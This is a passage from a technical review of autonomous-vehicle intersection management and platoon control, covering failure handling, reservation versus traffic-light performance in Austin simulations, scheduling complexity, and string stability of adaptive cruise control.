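None of these timing methods helps when a car stops dead, and closing the junction does not protect cars already inside or too close to stop. *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Au, Fok and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up that Stone co-wrote, gives an example with four cars in which car B loses power in the middle of the junction. If the other three brake, their momentum carries them into a collision. All three would escape if car A turned right while C and D carried on. But A cannot reliably predict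 what C will do, and a wrong prediction could send it into C's path. If a slow car also blocks A's right, A has no escape.

One solution is to plan for failures before a car enters the intersection. When a car requests a reservation, the manager simulates a list of failures, such as a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power, at every moment of the crossing. For each one, it looks for instructions that would keep the remaining cars from colliding. Each car either continues as planned or steers in a given direction and stops, so the instructions are quick to compute. The manager reserves the space these manoeuvres need, and refuses the request if it cannot find a plan for every failure on the list.

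This protects only against the listed failures, and only if the manager detects them within a set time. Au and colleagues see no obvious way to cover every failure except to let one vehicle into the junction at a time.

*R2IM*, by Khayatian, Dedinsky and colleagues, comes close to doing that. A surveillance system compares each car's position with its plan, and the manager declares an emergency if the two differ too much. The manager also spaces the cars so that each can still stop before entering the junction until the car ahead has left it. At the simulated top speed of 20.1 metres per second, with braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 29 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the warning arrives.

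One paper proves that no collision can happen inside the intersection as long as only one car at a time departs from its plan, whether because of a fault or because it deliberately reported a false route. In 20 simulated hours with 500 injected faults, 110 of the faults could have caused an accident, but none did.

Protecting against a single breakdown reduces capacity. R2IM always passed fewer cars than RIM. It also passed fewer than a fixed-cycle traffic light once arrivals exceeded about 0.05 cars per lane per second, or 180 an hour, which is light traffic. Above that rate, the protection eliminated the reservation system's capacity advantage over the traffic light, although the light offers no such protection.

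Traffic in the simulation returned to normal after each emergency, but the simulation removed the broken-down car after 10 seconds, sooner than a tow truck could. *Resilient Intersection Management With Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance* aims to keep as much traffic as possible moving past an obstacle that stays in place. A failure of communication, control or positioning can also cause gridlock, and *A-DRIVE* (2022) proposes a way for cars to detect and clear it by radio. When some vehicles have no radio, the cars rely on their own sensors instead.

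### Safety filters and proofs

A safety filter lets a vehicle drive freely within limits that keep it safe. Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management*, built one for junctions at KTH in Stockholm. They wrote its requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always" and "eventually". A vehicle must eventually reach its exit, always obey the road rules, and never enter space that a vehicle with higher priority has reserved.

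The software then works backwards from the exit to find every combination of position, heading, speed and time from which the vehicle can still meet those requirements. It trims this set to fit the vehicle's expected entry time and a chosen exit window. The vehicle may drive anywhere within the resulting corridor through space and time. During the crossing, it can request the highest and lowest acceleration that will keep it in the corridor.

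A longer exit window improves safety by tolerating more variation in driving, but it reduces capacity by keeping other vehicles out for longer. A window that is too short may leave no feasible path. In simulations with three vehicles and a two-second window, computing a corridor took 1.2 to 2.6 seconds, and a request for acceleration limits took less than 2 milliseconds on average. The limits are fast enough for real driving, but a car would have to request its corridor well before it reached the junction. The guarantee also depends on vehicles staying in their corridors. A vehicle that breaks down in its corridor will still be there after its reserved time ends, when the software may have assigned that space to others.

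Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2024), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols*, prove results about radio failures. Their vehicles have no manager and agree among themselves who goes next. Each vehicle acts on what it knows, and it knows something only if that is true in every situation consistent with its memory and sensor readings. So if a car with a dead transmitter might be waiting in another lane, a vehicle that hears nothing from that lane cannot conclude that it is empty.

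The paper shows that such protocols can be safe and live even when some transmitters fail permanently or drop occasional messages. The same analysis covers older vehicles with no radio. In the paper, a "crash failure" means that a vehicle has stopped taking part in the protocol, not that it has hit anything. The analysis assumes that every vehicle's receiver still works, so the proofs cover vehicles that don't transmit, but not one that stops in the middle of the junction.

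### If the manager itself fails

If the manager stops responding, no car can get a new reservation, so no more cars enter once those with reservations have crossed. Au and colleagues describe the protocol as fail-safe in this respect. If a car breaks down during the outage, the result should resemble the second row of the crash table, about three wrecks, because the manager grants no reservations and sends no warnings. A manager that keeps running without detecting the crash is much more dangerous.

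An intersection manager that stops sending messages also reduces the junction's capacity to zero. If vehicles arrived at 5 per second, as in the three-lane crash tests, a ten-minute outage would leave 3,000 waiting. Each incoming lane would hold 250 of them in a queue about 1.75 kilometres long.

Dresner and Stone's manager can imitate a stop sign, but only while it is working, so the cars need their own fallback. Ordinary right-of-way rules are the obvious choice, but the mini-car experiment did not implement them. In R2IM, a car that stops receiving messages from the manager treats this as an emergency and brakes if it can still stop in time. Crossroads+ also stops the cars, and Khayatian and colleagues leave the restart to future work.

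A manager could also keep working but make a mistake, such as giving two cars the same tile at the same time. Cars that ignore near misses would then collide. R2IM's surveillance would give no warning, because both cars would be where the manager had scheduled them to be. One defence is for cars to keep using their own sensors to avoid collisions, as they do in *A safe and robust autonomous intersection management system*, where a central unit sets each car's speed. Such cars need wider gaps than Dresner and Stone's, or they would brake at every near miss.

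## Why can reservations do worse than traffic lights when traffic is heavy?

Reservations do best in simulations of a single junction with similar traffic on every road. Results are mixed in models of real streets. Patel (2019), in *Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the traffic lights in computer models of Austin, Texas, with first-come, first-served reservations. Around Lamar Boulevard and 38th Street, at half of full demand, automated cars took an average of 1.16 minutes with reservations and 1.75 with lights. At full demand (16,284 vehicles in four hours), they averaged 31.98 minutes with reservations and 1.94 with lights. Human drivers with lights averaged 25.95 minutes, so reservations more than cancelled the benefit of automating every car.

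### The Austin results

Simulating every tile at every junction would take too long for a whole district, so Patel used a coarser model. It divides each road into short cells and moves cars from cell to cell as space allows. Each junction consists of a few large regions, each of which can pass a limited number of cars per time step. Human drivers take 1 second to react and automated cars take 0.5 seconds, so automated cars follow more closely, which nearly doubles road capacity. The traffic lights run on fixed timings.

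The table gives the average travel time per vehicle in minutes. "Existing control" means traffic lights, or ordinary merging where a freeway has no lights.

| Network and demand | Human drivers, existing control | Automated cars, existing control | Automated cars, reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamar and 38th, 50% | 3.11 | 1.75 | 1.16 |
| Lamar and 38th, 75% | 12.61 | 1.83 | 10.87 |
| Lamar and 38th, 100% | 25.95 | 1.94 | 31.98 |
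| Congress Avenue, 50% | 2.54 | 2.26 | 1.52 |
| Congress Avenue, 100% | 19.93 | 3.75 | 8.05 |
| Interstate 35, 100% | 14.81 | 4.25 | 14.16 |
| Mopac Expressway, 100% | 2.78 | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| US-290, 100% | 8.21 | 5.99 | 5.48 |
| Downtown, 100% | 17.23 | 8.43 | 3.80 |

On Congress Avenue, reservations were faster than lights at half and three-quarters of full demand, about equal at 85 per cent, and slower at full demand. (Patel credits reservations with a gain at every level in his discussion of the avenue, but his figures contradict this.) Reservations made journeys longer on Interstate 35, where cars join by merging and there is no red-light time to save. They helped a little on US-290, where lights control most of the access.

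The best result by far was in downtown Austin, where shorter headways cut travel time by 51 per cent and reservations cut the remaining time by 55 per cent, a total reduction of 78 per cent. Most downtown junctions have lights, and drivers there can take another street when one backs up. The models of Lamar and 38th Street and of Congress Avenue had no alternative routes.

The gap between 1.94 minutes with lights and 31.98 with reservations probably overstates how much reservations slow traffic. Levin (2017), in *Modeling and Optimizing Network Infrastructure for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated Lamar and 38th Street without shortening the headways and found travel times of 26.38 minutes with lights and 32.46 with reservations. Shorter headways seem to have cut travel time by more than 90 per cent with lights and by almost nothing with reservations. The order in which cars cross is unlikely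 to explain all of that difference. Levin's like-for-like difference of 23 per cent is a safer estimate of how much reservations increase travel time at this site.

The tests also favoured reservations by comparing them with non-adaptive lights. Boyles, Levin and colleagues (2015), who first reported the Austin results in *Transit Demand and Routing after Autonomous Vehicle Availability*, point out that reservations respond to traffic as it arrives and so should be compared with adaptive lights. Against those, reservations might have started to do worse at a lower level of demand.

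### Fairness to side streets

First come, first served gives every waiting car an equal claim, whether it is alone on a side street or has fifty cars behind it. Levin illustrates the problem with a three-lane main road that can carry 3,600 vehicles an hour and crosses a one-lane side street that can carry 1,200. In six seconds, the junction can pass six main-road cars, two side-street cars, or a mixture such as three main-road cars and one side-street car. Six main-road cars and two side-street cars arrive in each of the first two six-second steps, and none arrive after that.

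A traffic light would normally serve the main road first. All 12 main-road cars cross without delay, and the four side-street cars wait 12 seconds each, for a total delay of 48 seconds. A first-come, first-served reservation system lets three main-road cars and one side-street car through in each step. The side street's total delay falls to 24 seconds, but the main road's rises from zero to 72, so the combined delay doubles to 96 seconds. The longest wait is still 12 seconds.

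The side street gains an advantage because only the car at the front of a lane can request a reservation. A lone side-street car can do so as soon as it arrives, while a main-road car must first wait for the cars ahead of it. When the side-street car crosses, it uses as much of the junction's time as three main-road cars crossing side by side.

At the ramps of Interstate 35, the bias seems to be reversed. Levin found that most of the extra delay fell on cars joining the freeway, possibly because cars in three freeway lanes can send requests faster than cars in one ramp lane. In both places, the rule divides capacity without regard to how much each road needs. Earlier studies missed the problem because, as Levin notes, they tested junctions where every road had the same capacity and number of lanes.

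### Full roads, lost green waves and slow crossings

A shortage of capacity at one junction can spread to the next. A 70-metre block holds about ten stationary cars in each lane. If five more cars a minute enter a lane than leave it, an empty block fills in two minutes. After that, cars at the junction upstream cannot cross into the block even when every tile is free, and they hold up the cars behind them, which may be going elsewhere. The junctions around Lamar and 38th Street are close together, and Patel considers this spillback the most likely reason for the long delays there.

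Reservations can also break up a green wave, in which successive lights turn green as a group of cars reaches them. In another of Levin's examples, six main-road cars and two side-street cars would all reach junction B 24 seconds after the start, but the main-road cars have to pass junction A first. The side-street cars turn onto their approach to B at 6 seconds and immediately reserve their passage. The main-road cars cannot request a reservation until they have passed A, at 12 seconds, so they each wait 6 seconds at B, for a total of 36 seconds. Well-timed lights would have held the two side-street cars instead, for a total of 12 seconds.

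The manager at B could delay its reply in case a larger group is coming, but cars on a longer side street could send their requests even earlier. It also can't safely revoke a reservation once the larger group appears. On 38th Street, two neighbouring lights were timed to give a green wave. Cars on Medical Parkway, which crosses 38th Street, had an approach longer than the distance between the two lights, so they could often request a reservation before the cars on 38th Street did.

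Reservations also do worse in heavy traffic because slow cars occupy tiles for longer. The effect is worst when the whole junction is a single tile, because only one car can cross at a time. If the tile is 20 metres wide, a 5-metre car must travel 25 metres to clear it. That takes 1 second at 25 metres a second and 5 seconds at 5 metres a second, so capacity drops from 3,600 cars an hour to 720. Lower capacity leads to more refused reservations, which slow more cars and reduce capacity again, as in the jams of Dresner and Stone's prototype.

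Slow crossings probably contributed little to the Austin results, since the model gives each region of a junction a fixed capacity. Patel's runs do not separate the effects of fairness, spillback and lost green waves, so their relative importance is unknown.

### When a faster junction draws cars onto the wrong road

Drivers choose their own routes, and a local improvement can lead them to choices that slow everyone down. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known case in 1968. In a common textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two routes. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a motorway, and the southern route is a motorway followed by a narrow road. Each motorway takes 45 minutes however busy it is. Each narrow road takes one minute for every 100 cars that use it. Drivers split evenly between the routes, so every trip takes

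2,000 / 100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The city then opens a short link between the two narrow roads, which takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to use both narrow roads needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow until all 4,000 do the same. Every trip now takes

4,000 / 100 + 4,000 / 100 = 80 minutes.

No driver can save time by going back to a motorway, because that trip would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The new link has made everyone's trip 15 minutes longer.

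*Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) shows that changing how a junction is controlled can have a similar effect without any new road. Two of its three paradoxes are the fairness and green-wave examples, and the third concerns route choice. In the route-choice example, with numbers from Levin's dissertation, an approach road splits into a main road, which takes 80 seconds to drive, and a back street, which takes 60. They meet again at a junction that leads to an exit road. The approach and exit roads take 30 seconds each. Demand is 1,800 cars an hour, and the back street can carry only 1,200.

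A traffic light at the junction gives the main road 60 seconds of green, then the back street 10. The main route takes about 140 seconds. The back-street route takes about 150, which is 120 seconds plus an average wait of nearly 30 at the light. (Levin's text gives 170, which does not match his figures for the roads, but the back-street route is slower either way.) Every driver therefore takes the main road, which has room for them all.

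Reservations remove most of the wait, so the back-street route now takes little more than 120 seconds and every driver prefers it. The queue on the approach road then grows by

1,800 − 1,200 = 600 cars an hour.

After an hour, a car joining the queue waits half an hour. The main road remains almost empty, but choosing it does not shorten the wait, because the queue is before the split. A driver who reaches the split finds both roads clear and takes the quicker one.

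Traffic also flows freely at the junction, so a manager that monitors only its own junction has no sign of trouble. To fix the problem, it would have to delay or charge back-street cars even when no car is waiting on the main road. Reservation systems exist largely to eliminate such delays. The example also assumes fixed demand, although faster roads may attract new trips.

### Starvation and the batch policy

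Some rules can instead keep cars on the side street from crossing. *Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management* (Au, Shahidi and Stone, 2011) describes an alley that meets a busy street. If cars far back on the street can make requests, a car in the alley may be refused every time it asks because another car has already reserved a tile it needs. A refused car keeps no place in line, so the car in the alley could wait forever.

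Their remedy is a batch policy, under which the manager holds requests briefly and then considers several together. (Tachet and colleagues' batches group cars by road, whereas these group requests by planned arrival time.) The manager ranks the requests in a batch by the cost of refusing them:

cost = *a* × (waiting time)*ᵇ*,

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. In the experiments *a* was 1 and *b* was 2, so doubling a car's wait made its cost four times as high. The manager sorted requests every half second, in batches that covered 3 seconds of planned arrivals.

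Ranking alone does not guarantee a car a turn, because reservations from earlier batches may already occupy the tiles it needs. Au and colleagues therefore add a lock. When a car's cost passes a threshold, the manager grants no reservations to cars whose paths cross that car's path until that car has its own reservation. They set the threshold at 700, which a car reaches after about 26.5 seconds (√700).

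Au (2011) proves in an appendix that with this lock every car eventually crosses. A waiting car's cost keeps rising, so the manager eventually locks its request. Only a finite number of cars can have a higher cost, and each batch serves at least one locked car, so the waiting car is eventually served. The proof requires every refused car to keep asking. It also assumes that no car stays inside the junction for ever, so it does not cover breakdowns. Unlike Miculescu and Karaman's guarantee, it does not limit how long a car may wait.

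Au and colleagues tested the first-come, first-served policy where two three-lane roads cross. They held traffic on the side road steady and raised traffic on the main road to 2,200 vehicles an hour in each lane. Delays rose more on the main road than on the side road. They attribute this to a detail of the protocol, which lets only the front car in each lane make requests, as in the Austin model. They expect the side road to suffer more when cars further back can make requests too.

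The batch policy cut average delay across both roads by a factor of about 3.6 when the main road was busy and each side-road lane carried 540 vehicles an hour. Side-road delays rose only slightly. When both roads carried equal traffic, the two policies performed almost the same, though batches did slightly worse in heavy traffic, perhaps because holding requests takes time.

### Why live junctions can still lock together

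A network can gridlock even if every junction in it is live, meaning that every waiting car eventually gets through. Au and colleagues show this with a simplified road map of positions that each hold one car, linked by arrows to the positions a car can move to next. In each time step, a car can move to its chosen position if that position is empty, the junction's manager permits the move, and no competing car gets there first.

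Hard gridlock, one of two kinds of gridlock, is a group of occupied positions whose arrows all lead to other positions in the same group, so no car in it can get out. This cannot happen on a map where every position can be reached from every other. Exits are always empty because cars disappear on arrival, so no exit can be in the group. Every car in the group has a path to an exit, and that path must leave the group somewhere, which contradicts the definition.

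Soft gridlock occurs when two or more cars form a ring in which each car's chosen next position is occupied by the car ahead. It therefore depends on where drivers want to go. Suppose four full one-way streets surround a city block, and the front car on each wants to turn into the next. Each manager would let its car through as soon as there was room, but no car can move to make room, even though no manager has refused anyone unfairly.

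In this model, a car can enter a position only if that position is already empty. The cars might in principle keep the ring moving by all advancing at the same moment, but that would require coordination between the junctions.

For cars with fixed routes, Au and colleagues prove that every car reaches its destination if three conditions hold:

- Every manager eventually admits a car that keeps asking for an empty position.
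- Competition for each position is fair, so a car that keeps trying eventually wins.
- No ring ever forms.

The batch policy with locking satisfies the first condition but does nothing about rings.

If cars can change route, some rings are harmless because a car can break them by turning off. Every car gets through as long as no group forms in which the cars block all of each other's useful next moves. Cars must also make progress without driving in circles, and must eventually take a useful alternative that keeps becoming free. Au and colleagues suggest laws requiring a car to try another route if it is stuck for too long, but they leave open how to prevent the remaining gridlocks. A simple method would be to keep at least one space empty in every loop of streets, but a junction's manager would need information about traffic well beyond that junction.

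### The best schedule is hard to compute

Planning many crossings together could avoid some of these losses, but the calculation quickly becomes difficult. Colombo and Del Vecchio (2012) proved in *Efficient algorithms for collision avoidance at intersections* that even checking whether a set of approaching cars can still avoid a collision is NP-hard. No known method solves every case without its computing time growing faster than any power of the number of cars. They proposed an approximate method whose computing time grows only as a power of that number.

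*Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling* (Del Vecchio, 2015) treats a junction with many conflict points as a factory. Cars are the jobs, and each conflict point is a machine that handles one job at a time. This scheduling problem is also NP-hard, but commercial software can solve it once it is written as a mixed-integer program like the one in AIM*.

Dasler and Mount (2015), in *On the Complexity of an Unregulated Traffic Crossing*, model cars that travel in straight lines, either across the map or up and down it, each with a deadline. They prove that deciding whether all the cars can arrive on time without colliding is as hard as 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle in which the task is to find whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions.

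The proof turns the puzzle into a traffic problem. Each true-or-false value becomes a pair of cars, each with one second to spare. Crossing cars force one of the pair to use its second at the start and the other to save it until the end, and which car waits first represents "true" or "false". More crossing cars carry these values across the map to places where a collision is unavoidable if a condition of the puzzle fails. A safe plan therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a quick method for planning traffic would also solve the puzzle quickly.

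Ten conflicting cars can be ordered in millions of ways, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take a computer 77 years to try at a billion per second. Good software skips most of these orders, and NP-hardness describes the worst cases rather than typical ones. Levin thinks current computers can easily do the exact calculation for one junction and one time step, because only a limited number of cars can enter in that time.

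Spillback, green waves and route choice all involve several junctions, so a planner that dealt with them exactly would face a much larger problem than the manager of a single junction does. One way to simplify the problem is to keep cars in one direction at a fixed speed and let only the crossing cars adjust. Dasler and Mount's method then takes time proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* cars, so going from 100 cars to 1,000 multiplies the work by about 15. Their example is a highway that has priority over a small road, an arrangement that first come, first served disrupts.

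### Better rules and mixed networks

Most of these failures come from serving cars first come, first served, not from reservations themselves. In Levin's downtown model, with ordinary headways and full demand, trips averaged 16.20 minutes with lights and 8.91 with first-come, first-served reservations. Favouring cars that move from long queues to short ones reduced the average to 7.46 minutes, and each junction can apply this rule using information from its neighbours. But first come, first served already worked well downtown, so the result does not show that the rule would prevent the failure at Lamar and 38th Street. Nor is the rule guaranteed to prevent the back-street paradox, in which traffic flows freely on both roads into the junction.

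A city could also keep lights where they work better than reservations. Patel tested this on the 174 downtown junctions with lights, again assuming that every car was automated. Each junction could have either lights or reservations, which gives more than 10⁵² possible arrangements, so he used shortcuts to search for good ones.

One shortcut was to simulate each junction separately, once with lights and once with reservations, and rank the junctions by the time reservations saved. This took less than 20 minutes of computing. The other was a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random arrangements and repeatedly combines the best of them. It needed 2,600 simulations of the whole network and usually gave slightly better results than the ranking.

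Total travel time was 6,443 hours with lights at every junction and 4,560 hours with reservations at every junction. Both methods found arrangements that took less than 4,560 hours with reservations at only about 40 per cent of junctions. When Patel did not fix the number of junctions with reservations, the genetic algorithm put them at 86 per cent of junctions and reduced the total to 4,229 hours, about 7 per cent less than with reservations everywhere. The main benefit of mixing is therefore that a city could convert fewer than half of its junctions without making total travel time longer than if it converted them all.

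Patel tried to choose those junctions without simulation, using traffic counts, signal timings and road lengths to predict the best candidates, but the resulting arrangements did worse than random ones. He suspects that the value of converting one junction depends on how the neighbouring junctions operate.

The best arrangements placed reservations in unbroken chains along busy roads. On average, about five times as many cars drove straight through each of these junctions as through each junction that kept its lights. Patel thinks the chains let traffic flow from one junction to the next much as a green wave does. When he increased the number of reservation junctions from 35 to 70, all but one of the original junctions stayed in the plan, so a city could build such a network in stages. Lamar Boulevard is among the roads with chains, even though reservations had done so badly around 38th Street,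 where the model gave drivers no other route.

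## What keeps a platoon stable, and what happens when its radio links fail?

Much of the gain in the Austin models came from shorter headways. Cars can drive that close together only if light braking at the front does not grow into an emergency stop at the back.

Suppose the lead car's speed rises and falls slightly in a steady rhythm. Each car behind it speeds up and slows down in the same rhythm, but by a larger or smaller amount. The amplification at a frequency ω is

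|Γ(ω)| = variation in a car's speed / variation in the speed of the car ahead.

A line of identical cars is string stable if |Γ(ω)| is at most 1 at every frequency. A car that overreacts only to slow changes still fails, because it will eventually encounter them.

The limit has to be strict because amplification compounds from car to car. If each car multiplies a disturbance by 1.1, a dip in speed of 1 metre a second at the front grows to 2.6 metres a second after ten cars and 6.7 after twenty. If the factor is 0.95, the same dip shrinks to 0.36 metres a second after twenty cars. A test with three cars would barely distinguish the two designs.

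### Why a fixed distance amplifies disturbances

The simplest way to run a platoon is for each car to measure the distance to the car ahead and hold it constant. Suppose the car ahead speeds up from 20 to 25 metres a second and its follower responds about a second late. The gap between them grows by about 5 metres. To restore the original distance, the follower must drive faster than 25 metres a second for a while, so the car behind it has to respond to this extra increase in speed as well as the original one.

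Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, proved that better tuning cannot cure this. Let |T(ω)| be the amplification under fixed-distance following. For any linear controller that keeps the car itself stable,

∫ ln |T(ω)| / ω² dω ≥ 0, taken over all frequencies from zero upwards.

The logarithm is positive at frequencies where the car amplifies a disturbance and negative where it damps one. No car can follow very rapid oscillations, so the logarithm is negative at high frequencies. Since the total cannot be negative, the logarithm must be positive at other frequencies. A designer can move the amplification to other frequencies or spread it out, but cannot remove it. The result depends on a command changing the car's acceleration, which changes its speed and, through speed, its position.

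In their example, amplification peaks at 1.21 for disturbances that repeat about every seven seconds. In their simulation of six cars 5 metres apart, the leader accelerated from rest to 20 metres a second in 12 seconds, and the cars furthest back strayed furthest from their proper distance. In a longer line, the rear cars would eventually reach the limits of their engines and brakes, or collide.

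Using the same sensors to measure the distances to several cars ahead does not solve the problem for linear controllers, as *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (2018) notes. Seiler and colleagues also proved that tracking the car behind as well does not solve it, at least when the controller gives both neighbours equal weight.

### Time gaps and the leader's data

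One remedy is to let the distance grow with speed. The car then keeps a time gap *h*, the time it would take to cover the distance to the car ahead. Headway is slightly longer because it is measured from front to front. In the earlier example, a follower with a one-second gap should be 5 metres further back at 25 metres a second than at 20. It already fell back that far by responding late, so it doesn't need to catch up.

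Klinge and Middleton (2009), in *Time Headway Requirements for String Stability of Homogeneous Linear Unidirectionally Connected Systems*, calculated how long the gap must be. A time gap reduces the amplification to

|Γ(ω)| = |T(ω)| / √(1 + *h*²ω²),

so the shortest gap that could keep it at or below 1 everywhere is

*h*₀ = the largest value, over all frequencies, of √((|T(ω)|² − 1) / ω²).

With a shorter gap, the effect of disturbances grows exponentially with the number of cars. With a longer one it stays below a fixed limit, however long the line. When slow disturbances are the hardest to damp, the formula reduces to

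*h*₀ = √(2 / *k*),

where *k* is the acceleration the controller commands for each metre of error in the gap. Seiler and colleagues' example has a *k* of 1, which gives a gap of 1.4 seconds. At 20 metres a second that is 28 metres, compared with the 5 metres they wanted.

The gap also depends on actuator lag, the delay between a command and the engine's or brakes' response to it. A common ACC design commands an acceleration of

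(speed difference + λ × gap error) / *h*,

where λ sets how quickly the car corrects its distance. If the actuator has a lag of τ seconds, the amplification is at most 1 when

(λ − τω²)² + (1 − 2τ/*h*)ω² ≥ 0.

The first term is never negative, but it is zero at one frequency, so the second term must not be negative either. The condition is therefore

*h* ≥ 2τ.

A car whose brakes lag by half a second needs a gap of at least one second, whatever the value of λ.

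The other remedy is to send every car the leader's position by radio. Seiler and colleagues gave equal weight to that position and to each car's distance from the car ahead. In their example, the peak amplification fell from 1.21 to 0.605, so every disturbance shrank as it travelled back, and the cars could keep a fixed distance.

The weights matter because a car that used only the leader's data would not pass disturbances back, but it also would not react if the car just ahead slowed unexpectedly. CACC usually combines a time gap with data from the car ahead, which allows a shorter gap than ACC. A platoon in the strict sense keeps a fixed distance and depends on its radio even more than CACC does.

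### Cruise control on real cars

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models with factory-fitted ACC from two manufacturers. Each car followed a lead car through programmed speed changes, for more than 1,200 miles in total. The researchers fitted a model to each car's behaviour at its shortest and longest following settings, and found all seven cars string unstable at both.

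They were not close to the limit. If *k*₁ is the strength of a car's response to a gap error and *k*₂ the strength of its response to a speed difference, their model without its sensing delay is string stable when

*k*₁*h*² + 2*k*₂*h* ≥ 2.

With the fitted values, none of the 14 combinations of car and setting exceeds 0.9. The weak point is the response to speed differences, which is 13 to 41 per cent as strong as in the ACC design above. A gentle response is probably more comfortable for the people in the car, but it leaves more for the next car to correct. One full-size sedan kept a gap of about 0.8 seconds at its closest setting, but with the same responses it would have needed about 2.5 seconds.

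The researchers then put seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car at 50 miles an hour. The lead car slowed by 6 miles an hour. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the seventh slowed by 25 miles an hour, reaching the speed at which its ACC switches off and hands control back to the driver. The drop in speed grew by about 23 per cent per car. At that rate, the eleventh follower would have stopped.

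The model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 miles an hour, so the fitted values may understate how unstable the real cars are. But Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers in the same way, and they point out that these systems could still amplify disturbances less than people do.

Tests on real roads by Vicente Milanés and Steven Shladover showed that ACC with a radio link between cars can be string stable, though no car on sale in 2019 had such a link. *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Razzaghpour, Shahram and colleagues, 2021) cites studies suggesting that ACC hardly changes motorway capacity, while CACC could double the capacity of a lane if most cars had it.

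### One steady car among twenty

Each car multiplies the disturbance it receives, so a single car that damps disturbances strongly can make up for many that amplify them. If 21 cars on a circular track each amplify a disturbance by a factor of 1.1, it is 7.4 times as large after one lap. With one more car that passes on only a tenth of what reaches it, the disturbance comes back at 0.74 of its original size.

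Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, ran experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres round. They told the drivers to follow closely and to catch up whenever a gap opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared every time, without any obstacle or lane change. One car then switched to a controller that held roughly the average speed of the traffic, slowing further only when it got too close to the car ahead, and the waves died away. Compared with periods when waves were present, fuel use fell by up to 40 per cent and traffic flow rose by up to 15 per cent.

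Piccoli's *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a run with 22 cars in which controlling one car cut fuel use by 43 per cent and episodes of heavy braking by 98 per cent. The stop-and-go wave returned when that car went back to manual driving.

The controlled car needed little outside help. In one version, an observer chose the target speed and sent it to the car. In another, the car estimated the target from its own recent speed. A trained human driver told to hold a steady speed also calmed the traffic. But drivers on the ring couldn't overtake or cut into the gap that opened in front of the steady car, as drivers on a motorway can.

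The CIRCLES consortium of universities, working with Nissan, General Motors and Toyota, tested the idea on an open road, Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. The team ran 100 partly automated cars in the morning rush hour for five days, while almost 300 cameras on roadside poles recorded the traffic. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (Carpio, Almatrudi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team added estimates of the traffic further ahead to the cars' standard ACC because it is not string stable by itself. The project aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10 per cent more energy-efficient.

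Three months after the test, while colleagues were still analysing the data, Piccoli wrote that preliminary evidence showed a significant effect, but gave no figure. The effect is much harder to measure than on the ring, where every car carried a fuel recorder. On the motorway, the team has to estimate other drivers' fuel use from their speed, their acceleration and the slope of the road. Carpio and colleagues say the evaluation depends heavily on the accuracy of those estimates, which they were still checking in 2025 against a Toyota RAV4 on a test stand. Traffic also varies from day to day, and the cameras record more than 150,000 vehicles daily, so the effect of 100 cars has to be large to be detectable. The test showed that such a fleet can operate in rush-hour traffic, but the ring remains the stronger evidence that it saves fuel.

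### When messages go missing

Razzaghpour and colleagues simulated lines of 5 to 25 vehicles, each receiving messages from every vehicle ahead of it. The vehicles sent ten messages a second, and the simulation randomly discarded up to 60 per cent of the messages. When a message was lost, the receiving vehicle treated the sender's last reported speed as its current speed. One set of runs used CACC with a 0.8-second gap, and another used a platoon with a fixed 15-metre gap.

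With 25 vehicles and 60 per cent of messages lost, the difference in speed between the fastest and slowest vehicles at each moment averaged 0.26 metres a second for CACC and 0.67 for the fixed-distance platoon. Both still did better than ACC. The platoon did worse than CACC because the fixed-distance rule depends more on fresh data, not because its gap was shorter. At 20 metres a second, the top speed in these runs, CACC keeps a gap of 16 metres, almost the same as the platoon's, and at lower speeds it drives closer.

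If 60 per cent of messages are lost at random, a vehicle still receives one from each sender every quarter of a second on average. Only about 0.6 per cent of one-second periods pass without a message from the vehicle ahead. The chance that at least one vehicle is in such a gap rises with the length of the platoon. With 24 followers, it is about one in seven at any given moment.

A controller can also allow for lost messages in advance. In *Stochastic String Stability of Vehicle Platoons via Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Acciani, Frasca and colleagues (2019) designed one that switches between two rules. The car uses a message together with its own sensor readings when one arrives, and relies on its sensors alone when none does. They chose the rules so that the car's average behaviour matches that of a string-stable car with perfect radio, which means reacting more strongly to the messages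 that get through. If half the messages are lost, the car responds twice as strongly to each of the rest.

The average can hide bad runs, so the design also keeps individual runs as close to the average as it can. Requiring almost every run to damp disturbances would mean a longer time gap. Acciani and colleagues cite earlier work that reached a similar conclusion about ordinary controllers, whose behaviour becomes unacceptable as losses rise unless the time gap rises too.

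### The gap a platoon needs without radio

When the radio fails completely, CACC turns into ACC, and the gap that was safe for one is too short for the other. A controller developed by Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues, which many later studies use, shows the size of the difference. With the settings in Aguilera, Jaque and colleagues (2026), *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays*, it runs at a gap of 0.6 seconds. It commands 0.2 metres per second squared for each metre of gap error. Without the radio signal, and leaving out air resistance, Klinge and Middleton's formula gives

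*h*₀ = √(2 / 0.2) = 3.2 seconds.

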